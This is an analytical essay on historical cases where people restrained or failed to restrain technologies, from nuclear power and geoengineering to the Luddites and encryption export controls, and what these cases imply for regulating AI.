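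Critics of the essay single out the electric car, which sold about as well as the petrol car in the United States around 1900. Maas attributes its decline to masculine taste and the appeal of touring, but the critics think batteries were the real problem. Prices support the critics. By 1912 a buyer could get a petrol car for $650, while an electric roadster cost about $1,750, had a shorter range and was hard to charge outside the cities. Taste could have made the gap worse, because low sales gave companies less reason to improve batteries. But a driver who chose a petrol car because it was cheaper and had a longer range was not refusing a valuable technology.

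### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space. In the version Heninger studied, aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

According to Heninger, opponents have stopped geoengineering at three successive stages: research, outdoor experiments and use. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 the number had passed 50 a year. Funding agencies rarely paid for outdoor experiments because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that researchers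 proposed. In 2021, for example, a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. Without experiments, governments do not know enough about the risks to use the technology.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from the three case studies, Rick Korzekwa points out that the objection to geoengineering experiments is circular. Opponents object because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but nobody can show that without experiments.

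Whether this counts as refusing a valuable technology depends on how dangerous geoengineering is. Heninger thinks its risks are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. Scientists quoted by CleanTechnica (2026) fear that uncoordinated injections could disturb regional rainfall, and complain that there has been "no rigorous modelling assessment" of different scenarios. They exaggerate a little, since climate modellers have been running comparisons for more than a decade, but their models still disagree about regional effects. If the scientists are right about the danger, governments have simply been prudent. Countries have also lost little by waiting so far. The particles would act within months or a few years, so a country can put off the decision until warming does more damage.

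The refusal has weakened since Heninger's study. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. The American company Make Sunsets sells credits for releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, though in amounts far too small to affect the climate. Another, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes the technology industry's growing interest, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that advocates increasingly present such methods as an emergency remedy.

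Scientists' disapproval was enough to hold back solar radiation modification while the work needed their cooperation and public grants, but a company with private investors can do without both. Lawmakers have begun to respond. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), many US state legislatures considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to prohibit or restrict the technology, and Tennessee and Florida have banned its use.

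### Nuclear power

American officials once expected nuclear power to spread much further than it did. *The axis of US decline*, a commentator's newsletter, describes a 1960s plan by the Atomic Energy Commission for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000. Goreham (2025) quotes a 1973 forecast by President Nixon.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors in 2000 | 1,000 | 104 |
| Share of US electricity in 1985 | more than 25% | about 16% |
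| Share of US electricity in 2000 | more than 50% | about 20% |

Heninger traces the American refusal to local protests. In the early 1960s, campaigners stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and groups like theirs grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger does not know whether activists intended this or whether the regulators had no reason to care about costs.

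The slowdown then reinforced itself. Korzekwa notes that until about 1970 each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost of building more, as later happened with solar panels. When companies built fewer reactors, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged new orders. People who want to stop a technology may therefore be able to do so without a ban, by keeping it expensive long enough for competing technologies to overtake it.

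Other countries made the choice more openly. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their government had closed the country's four plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided that year to close its plants too. Heninger cites an estimate that shutting half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

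The French government, by contrast, announced a huge programme of reactor building after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and reactors now produce about 70% of French electricity. Imposing a technology from above can also lead people to refuse it later. *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Taiwan's one-party government expanded nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s with little regard for local opposition. The paper argues that people who come to see a technology as "the dictator's project" may reject it once they are free to.

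Heninger's estimate of what the United States gave up depends heavily on what nuclear power would have replaced. Suppose nuclear power had produced another 20% of the country's electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, in place of coal. If it were $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so about 20,000 fewer people would die each year. But if nuclear power had replaced natural gas, Americans would save almost nothing, and about 2,000 fewer people would die each year. Both estimates assume much lower construction costs, such as those of South Korea, which builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price.

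Regulation and protest also explain only part of the gap between the forecasts and the outcome. A thousand one-gigawatt reactors running 70% of the time would have produced about 6,100 terawatt-hours a year, far more than the 3,800 or so that the whole country generated in 2000. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year when planners made these forecasts. At that rate it would have grown sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Utilities were already cancelling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and they could burn coal or gas instead. So even with friendly regulators, the United States would have built far fewer than a thousand reactors.

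Several countries have begun to reverse their refusals of nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, but Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and the Italian cabinet approved a bill that year to allow nuclear power again. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, most voters in a referendum supported restarting it, but too few people took part for the result to count.

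In the United States, President Trump ordered faster reactor licensing in 2025. Goreham reports that companies are restarting closed nuclear plants, partly to power AI, although new reactors remain expensive and slow to build. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) objects that the government is undermining nuclear safety rules for the sake of AI. The American refusal lasted more than forty years, while electricity demand mostly grew slowly and gas became cheap. It is under pressure because AI companies now want a lot of power quickly.

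### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers. This needs far fewer people and takes about two months, instead of many months or years. The campaign group 1Day Sooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part in such trials for Covid-19. Researchers ran one in Britain, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials.

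Heninger attributes the general caution about these trials largely to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people. The US Congress established the system in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. If a board approves a trial that goes wrong, critics blame the board. If it approves one that saves many lives, the researchers get the credit, and if it blocks such a trial, hardly anyone notices. Nobody can appeal its decisions. A board therefore has strong reasons to be cautious, even when the public might gain from faster research.

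AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months. Heninger spreads total US losses from the pandemic, $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months, which gives $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 deaths for two months. Comparing deaths in the years before and after the vaccines gives only about 20,000 deaths. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another study's estimate that the trials could have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months, saving between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life.

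The two-month estimate looks optimistic. It depends on researchers finishing their preparations by July 2020, but Heninger also writes that growing the virus, finding a safe dose and getting approval take at least eight months. Researchers would have had to start by November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Heninger's faster option, exposing volunteers directly to someone with Covid-19, would have avoided the delay but put them at much greater risk.

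*Pandemic clinical trials* points out that in October 2020 the FDA told vaccine makers to collect two months of safety data on half of their participants, another obstacle unrelated to infecting people. Faster proof that a vaccine worked would not have shortened that wait. Researchers could have run a separate safety trial at the same time, as Heninger's scenario assumes, but they would have had to pay for it and start it early. Ethical caution was therefore only one of several causes of the delay.

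People never completely refused challenge trials, either. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018, for diseases including malaria, cholera and influenza. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* describes the months of argument before the British trial. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* reports that a later study found such trials largely safe. That finding may make boards more willing to approve them.

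### Cloning and embryo editing

People have refused human cloning more completely than any other technology on Grace's list. Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Companies now use the same basic method to clone customers' pets and polo ponies. Yet cloning people is forbidden or unthinkable, and thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

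Heritable embryo editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on to children. About 75 countries prohibit using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

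Grace finds it striking that many countries hold back from these techniques without any explicit agreement, although she thinks the techniques would make a country more competitive. Barnett and colleagues' answer about cloning, that any advantage would be slow to appear, also applies to editing, since an edited baby takes as long to grow up as any other. Most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can also do so without editing, by having a fertility clinic test several embryos and implant one that does not carry the disease.

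Investors have nevertheless begun to fund embryo editing. In 2025 a company called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether it can be made safe, and another, Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to correct disease-causing genes. Three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium the same year. Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, who has said that technology happens because it is possible. If embryo editing happens, funding from investors like him will be part of the reason.

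The refusal to clone humans has held up best, and it is also the one that requires people to give up the least. Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering on a scale that matters, but studying it is no longer taboo. Italy has done without nuclear power for more than 35 years, and its government now wants to bring it back.

### Who would have gained

In Heninger's cases the people who could have used the technology would have received only a small part of its benefits.

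| Technology | Benefit to everyone | Benefit to a likely user |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| More nuclear power in the US | Tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives | Part of a $16 billion annual saving, shared among companies and customers |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Trillions of dollars, and at least hundreds of thousands of lives | Perhaps billions of dollars in extra profit for one vaccine maker |

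Even the figure for vaccine makers is uncertain. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts it, because demand was not changing that quickly and the companies might have sold the same doses anyway. AI Impacts calls this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

The sums are also small compared with what people expect from AI. A saving of $16 billion a year was less than 0.1% of the American economy, so politicians could ignore it without voters noticing that they were poorer. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by two of Mechanize's future founders, argues that there have been very few technologies that could raise output tenfold. The closest are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and the paper finds no compelling evidence that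 regulation could have done more than delay their effects. It concludes that regulating AI might delay rapid growth, but nobody should be confident of holding it off for several decades.

There are too few comparable cases for anyone to be confident in either Grace's argument or Mechanize's. Some of the cases are also a poor guide to modern regulation, since no government existed when people began to farm and no eighteenth-century state could inspect factories across the world.

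Grace also argues that if advanced AI would probably kill everyone, as some people think, building it would be worse than useless to its makers, and they would have no economic incentive to do it. But this would deter developers only if they shared that belief. Many of them accept that there is some risk and still expect to come out ahead, so they are still tempted to build it.

### Whether the list is fair

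Maas and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had held back, so it is unsurprising that they found some. A list of 160 refusals would be impressive if there had been 200 tempting technologies, but not if there had been 20,000. Nobody has counted the tempting technologies, so we can't use the list to estimate how often refusal succeeds.

Maas argues that the true number of refusals is probably higher, because histories cover the weapons that armies built but may barely mention plans that officials quietly dropped. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when its developers gave it up for political or moral reasons. This is a fair point, but historians may also count too many refusals, since people may remember a project as a noble refusal when its engineers had privately concluded that it was hopeless.

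A fairer test would be to list the technologies that experts considered feasible and valuable in some past year, such as 1960, and find out what happened to each. Until someone does that, the collection mainly shows that people sometimes hold back from something valuable. Germany's nuclear phase-out is enough to show this. The German government knew how to run its reactors and had already paid for them, but it closed them, and the public was willing to bear the cost for years.

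In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, with much less for a pause of 1,000 years. He thinks ordinary regulation could pause AI for about 50 years without a global police state, because progress depends on a few clusters of skilled people and rarely simply moves abroad when one country stifles it.

### What carries over to AI

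Korzekwa expects social norms to matter for AI as they did in the three cases. A drug company that secretly infected volunteers would lose its reputation and perhaps its business, however much it stood to earn. Korzekwa believes the world would be much safer if people thought as badly of a company that defied regulations to build AI.

Norms of this kind depend on people being able to tell when somebody breaks the rules. Anyone who starts building a nuclear reactor in the United States soon attracts attention. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but an inspector might struggle to tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. The facilities may also become easier to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and that companies keep publishing better ways to train one model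 across many sites. Governments could then lose the ability to restrain AI even if nearly everyone had come to agree that they should, and they may not realise it until it has happened.

The taboo on geoengineering worked in a field that published one or two papers a year, whereas AI has a vast research literature and many thousands of people who have built their careers on it. Crutzen's example also suggests that such a taboo is fragile, since one respected scientist broke it.

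According to Maas, past refusals were also easier when a technology needed long and uncertain development with nothing to sell in the meantime, or when a single institution controlled it. Cancelling a nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, affected only a few contractors. AI companies sell each new model while they work on the next, so a halt would cost them money immediately. A reader of Heninger's essay drew a similar contrast with nuclear power, where investors wait many years for a return. The reader estimated that a company could train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, which would make it harder to win political support for strict rules.

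Restricting the use of AI might also slow its development less than similar restrictions slowed nuclear power. Reactor builders stopped improving because they had stopped building reactors, but an AI company could keep improving a model in its laboratory while selling little or nothing to the public. Korzekwa is very unsure how much this matters, partly because it is hard to say where testing ends and deployment begins.

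The most worrying difference between AI and nuclear power is how much harm one system could do. Somebody who fears nuclear waste can regard 100 reactors as about a tenth as bad as 1,000. But if each AI system had an independent 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, cutting their number from 1,000 to 100 would still leave a 63% chance of at least one. Korzekwa warns that a refusal as successful as America's refusal of nuclear power would then be inadequate. It could still satisfy people who mainly worry about losing their jobs, because an economy with a tenth as many AI workers would have far more work left for humans.

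## Forecasts of spread compared with what happened

Public opposition explains only part of why the United States built far fewer nuclear reactors than officials had forecast. Experts have often greatly overestimated how far technologies would spread, including some that hardly anybody opposed. To judge how much a refusal achieved, it helps to know how often such forecasts fail without one.

### How often experts were right

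In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success down to "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and lasers, and their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the predictions, so Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident.

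In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) found that about 80% of the 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He explains that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful, so forecasters could extend the trend.

Even in computing, Kahn and Wiener foresaw the spread of the technology better than its form. The economist John Kay points out that they expected people to use terminals connected to a huge central computer, not to own computers. People also can't tell from a steady trend how much computing power a particular job needs. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Computers improved enormously in that time but were still far from being able to do this.

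Later researchers have reported success rates from 14% to 76% for long-range forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) checked whether events happened close to the predicted year. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* describes a 2026 study of Japan's Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the group answered, and answer again. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020.

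| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | Experts agreed, on average, that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technologies at least 11 years ahead | It happened near the predicted year, give or take 30% of the wait | 14% |
| HSE University | 647 observations on 167 transport topics | The prediction came true | About 25% |
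| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | Somebody had a fully tested system, a product on sale or a system in trial use | 76%, with partial credit |

Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a forecast of laser-guided tank shells was right if any country had tested them successfully, even if no army had bought them. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a military need before buying. Their result suggests that experts are good at predicting what somebody will be able to build, but it is weak evidence of how well they predict spread. Forecasts about information technologies were again more accurate, scoring 87% against 65% for technologies with mainly physical effects, such as guns, vehicles and armour.

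In the Japanese surveys, experts' forecasts were least accurate for technologies that were just coming into use. The HSE researchers suggest that many of these technologies fail for economic rather than technical reasons. For example, experts found it hard to predict that battery cars would beat hydrogen cars, although engineers could build both.

These percentages are rough because many forecasts are vague. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* quotes a 1964 prediction that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Strict scoring rules can also produce odd results. A 1975 forecast predicted space antennas in 1985, and one study marked it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been in place in 1972.

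The choice of judge can matter even more. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but when the programmer Dan Luu scored the same list, he got 7%. Some forecasts are also too easy to show much skill. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky reports that the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein got about 35% of his predictions right, but the correct ones included a prediction that nobody would invent time travel.

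Kott and Perconti point out that researchers who check past forecasts rarely count the technologies that nobody predicted. The studies can therefore show how often experts expected too much, but not how often they expected too little.

### A reactor in every house

In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, predicted that uranium-235 would soon heat and light people's homes from a household supply. He thought a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. He promoted the idea in *Collier's* in 1940 and in *Popular Mechanics* in January 1941 (JF Ptak Science Books, 2015). Langer admitted that nobody had worked out any of this yet, but Brown and Duguid note that he called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

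Five years later, the physicist Clark Goodman explained to the oil industry why the details were difficult. A chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel, because too many neutrons escape from a smaller lump. Reactors that used natural uranium were far too bulky for vehicles. Pure uranium-235 would take up much less room, but a slight movement of the material that controlled the reaction might cause a violent explosion. Goodman therefore expected small engines to use a mixture with no more than about 20% uranium-235. They would still need heavy radiation shielding, which might take up more space than was saved on fuel.

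In 1958 Ford presented a design for a nuclear car, the Nucleon. Smithsonian Magazine's *Visions of Nuclear-Powered Cars Captivated Cold War America* quotes the company's admission that it had assumed reactors and shielding would someday become smaller and lighter. Engineers never solved the shielding problem for cars.

Brown and Duguid include scientific limits among the reasons Langer was wrong, but they emphasize politics, military interests and protest more. Those forces did affect nuclear power stations. The household reactor failed before protest could affect it, because nobody had a safe one to sell.

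Goodman's own forecasts were much better. He expected coal and water power to generate most electricity for the next fifty years, and in 1995 they still produced about 60% of it in the United States. He thought ships might be among the first vehicles to use nuclear engines, because they would rarely need refuelling, and the US Navy's first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. He also wrote that the change from oil to atomic energy "seems inevitable" but would "certainly not be rapid". Eighty years later, his prediction that the change would be slow has held up better than his view that it seemed inevitable.

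### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, showed a video telephone called the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public video booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost at least $16. In 1970 it began renting sets to businesses in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, roughly $1,300 in today's money. It expected a million sets to be in use by 1980. Chicago became the Picturephone's best market, but the number of sets there peaked at about 450 in 1973.

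Price was the most obvious problem. A video call used about as much network capacity as a hundred ordinary calls, so AT&T could not easily make it cheap. Many people also saw little benefit in being seen by a caller, and a set was useless unless the people they wanted to call had one too.

The lower the price of a video phone, the fewer of a person's contacts need to have one before it is worth renting. As a simplified example, suppose a manager has 200 business contacts and would pay $1 a month for each one she could see while they talked. At $160 a month, a video phone is worth renting only if 80% of her contacts already have one. At $10 a month, 5% would be enough. If video comes free with a computer she already owns, she needs only one contact who has it.

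### Supersonic airliners

In 1967 the US Federal Aviation Administration forecast a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, and 14 of them went into airline service. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights. Congress stopped paying for an American design in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype.

Concorde was very expensive to run. It burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet, but carried about 100 passengers instead of about 400. It was also loud. Aircraft flying faster than sound create a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance by causing 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and 27% of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Campaigners in several countries fought the new aircraft, and in 1973 the United States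 banned civil supersonic flight over land.

The ban was a deliberate restriction, but it can't explain the whole failure. Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, yet only British Airways and Air France bought it, and both belonged to governments that had paid to develop it. In January 1973, before the oil crisis and a few months before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes. But they knew the ban was likely. A smaller market meant spreading the development costs over fewer aircraft, so protest and expense made each other's effects worse.

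No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since Concorde retired in 2003, but companies and governments are trying again. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft past the speed of sound. That June, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flights over land and set a noise limit instead. NASA's X-59, designed to make a quiet thump instead of a sonic boom, first flew in October 2025. Boom wants to sell an airliner with 60 to 80 seats, but still has to build it and prove it safe. Lifting the ban would open many more routes, but airlines would still have to find enough passengers willing to pay for the fuel.

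### The electronic cottage

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the writer Alvin Toffler predicted that computers would move millions of jobs from offices and factories into the "electronic cottage". He thought office towers might stand half empty within his readers' lifetimes. But the share of Americans who worked mainly at home rose only from 2.3% in 1980 to 3.3% in 2000.

Some later forecasters expected the internet to let people leave their employers and work for themselves. Brown and Duguid checked this against official figures, which showed that the number of Americans self-employed outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first fall over a five-year period since 1960. This was good evidence against a mass departure from companies, but the figures did not measure how many employees worked from home.

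Slow connections helped keep people in offices, but organisations and habit mattered more as the technology improved. Managers were used to supervising people they could see, and staff worried that they would miss promotions if they stayed away. In 2010 the Chinese travel company Ctrip ran an experiment with call-centre workers who had volunteered to work from home. It sent some of them home for most of the week, and over nine months they did 13% more work than those who stayed in the office and were about half as likely to resign. But when the company let the home workers choose again, about half went back to the office, and many said they had been lonely.

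### Two forecasts that came true late

Video calls became cheap once people had fast internet connections and devices with cameras. Skype and Apple had made them free for millions of people before the Covid-19 pandemic began. Zoom's daily meeting participants then rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020.

Working from home grew just as suddenly. The economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimate that Americans worked about 7% of paid days at home in 2019, more than 60% in the spring of 2020, and about a quarter in recent years. *Prediction vs reality*, by the market research firm GWI, notes that most earlier forecasters had expected the change to come from employers trying to please younger workers, not from a pandemic.

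A determinist can fairly argue that both technologies needed only better computers and networks to spread. This is convincing for video calls, which were already spreading before the pandemic, but less so for home working. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of Americans who worked mainly at home grew by about 3% a year. At that rate, the share of days worked at home would have taken about 44 years to rise from 7% to 25%. Better video software might have sped this up, but the pandemic probably brought the change forward by decades.

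The form the technology would take was also not settled in advance. AT&T had planned to rent out a special device on its own network by the month, but people instead used software on computers and phones they had bought for other reasons. Toffler was closer to the truth than the forecasters who expected everyone to become self-employed, since most people who work from home kept their employers. Many go to the office for part of the week, and companies still set different rules. Amazon ordered its office staff back five days a week from January 2025, while many other firms kept a mixture of home and office work.

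These two revivals don't show that every failed forecast eventually comes true. Nobody has a reactor at home, and supersonic travel may stay rare even if it returns.

### What a failed forecast shows

A technology's failure to spread counts as a deliberate refusal only if the technology works, enough people want it at its real cost, and someone's decision stops them from having it. Langer's household reactor did not meet the first condition, because nobody was able to make one. Supersonic flight over land met the third, because it was banned, but it is much less clear that enough passengers would have paid the real cost.

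The businesses that turned down the Picturephone made a choice about whether a set was worth $160 a month, not about whether video calls should exist. Such refusals last only while the price stays high or the product stays poor, so they offer little reassurance to someone who wants to keep a technology out for good.

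## Technologies that spread in spite of opposition

People have also fought technologies by petitioning, passing laws and smashing machines, and they have often lost. These defeats are the best historical evidence that reluctance can't keep out a useful technology.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were skilled English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and about 1816. Many of them operated machines for a living, though people now use "Luddite" to mean someone who dislikes technology.

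Binfield (2004), who edited a collection of the Luddites' writings, describes complaints that varied by region. Around Nottingham, knitters made stockings on hand-powered frames. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap cloth, cut it up and sewed it into shoddy stockings, and who hired workers without the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. In Yorkshire, croppers trimmed woollen cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. They attacked the shearing frame, which needed much less skill. Around Manchester, crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms, often during food riots.

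The Luddites wanted better pay and limits on cheap untrained labour. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, some demanded a minimum wage. They had few legal ways to get what they wanted, because Parliament had repealed many of the old protections and had banned trade unions in 1799. War with Napoleon had also closed foreign markets, and food was expensive. Binfield thinks these hardships mattered more than the machines, which were the easiest target.

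The government responded with force. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and according to Grace's Guide, 12,000 troops were sent to the troubled areas. A poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* offers a £200 reward, several years' pay for a knitter. After Luddites murdered a Yorkshire mill owner, the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The revolt faded partly because of this force, but also because the government lifted its wartime trade restrictions, food prices fell, and some employers raised wages.

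Textile machinery spread in Britain despite opposition. By one contemporary count, Yorkshire had about 100 mechanical shears in 1806 and more than 1,400 in 1817, when about a third of its croppers had no work. Britain had roughly 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 100,000 twenty years later. Cotton weavers who worked at home earned about 20 shillings a week around 1805 and about 6 by the early 1830s. Much of that fall came before power looms were common, because too many people had taken up weaving.

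The Luddites were right to fear for their trades. The economist Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages grew much faster after 1840, but that was too late for most of the people who had broken machines.

A later group of machine-breakers had more success. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away their winter work. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines didn't return to those counties on the old scale. Farmers lost little by giving in, because labour there was so cheap that the machines saved them little money. A Yorkshire mill owner who gave up shearing frames, by contrast, would have lost business to rivals who kept them.

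### Presses, cotton machines and secret codes

Governments have far more power than rioters, but their controls have often failed too. Barnett and colleagues give printing, machinery exports and encryption as examples.

King Francis I of France banned printing altogether in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Catholic mass, but he backed down within weeks. His successor banned books from Protestant Geneva in 1551, but pedlars kept carrying them over the border. In England, Queen Mary gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control of most printing in 1557 and the power to search for illegal presses. English licensing laws also required printers to get official approval before publishing a book. Parliament let the last of these laws lapse in 1695, and printers soon set up in towns across the country.

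Barnett and colleagues count these controls as a failure because they did not stop Protestantism from growing. But most rulers wanted to control what people printed, not to get rid of the press, and some of them largely succeeded. Protestantism made little headway in Spain or Italy, although the Inquisition was a large part of the reason.

The Ottoman Empire is a better example of holding back the press itself. Jews in Istanbul were printing by the 1490s, but no Muslim there ran a press for Turkish books until 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned such presses or too few readers wanted printed books.

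Britain's ban on exporting machinery began with stocking frames in the 1690s, and Parliament later extended it to cotton machines and metalworking tools. Britain also barred skilled workers from emigrating. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the export ban also covered models and plans, and whoever brought a case would receive half of any penalty.

Foreign governments were eager for British methods, and ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* notes that they particularly wanted to make cannon as good as Britain's. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States having memorized the designs, and was soon building a mill in Rhode Island. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's notes on the historian David Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machines at major ports and insuring them against seizure.

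*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) concludes from Board of Trade records that Britain's restrictions on machinery exports and skilled workers' emigration became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. They also divided British industry, because mill owners wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors while machine makers wanted to export them. A member of Parliament complained in an 1826 debate (Hansard, *Exportation of Machinery*) that machine makers had to turn away orders worth £20,000 while skilled workers emigrated to build the same machines abroad. Charles Babbage agreed in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that the ban had sacrificed the machine makers. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and ended the machinery ban in 1843.

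The third example is strong encryption, which the United States classed as a weapon during the Cold War, so nobody could export it without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Officials investigated him for three years but never charged him, so Barnett and colleagues overstate the government's response when they describe it as "prosecuting developers".

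In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials obtain the key. Hardly anyone bought it, and the government abandoned it within about three years. The export rules on encryption lasted longer. Under them, American companies could usually sell web browsers abroad only if they used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days with borrowed computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. Some websites kept supporting the weak encryption, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it.

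### Test-tube babies

In vitro fertilisation, or IVF, means fertilising an egg outside the body and then placing the embryo in a woman's womb. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* cites a 1969 Harris poll in which most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". From 1975 the US government could not fund IVF research unless a national ethics board approved it, and the government did not appoint the board until 1978. According to Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*, almost all American research on human eggs stopped. In Britain, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe carried on, and in July 1978 their patient Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first IVF baby.

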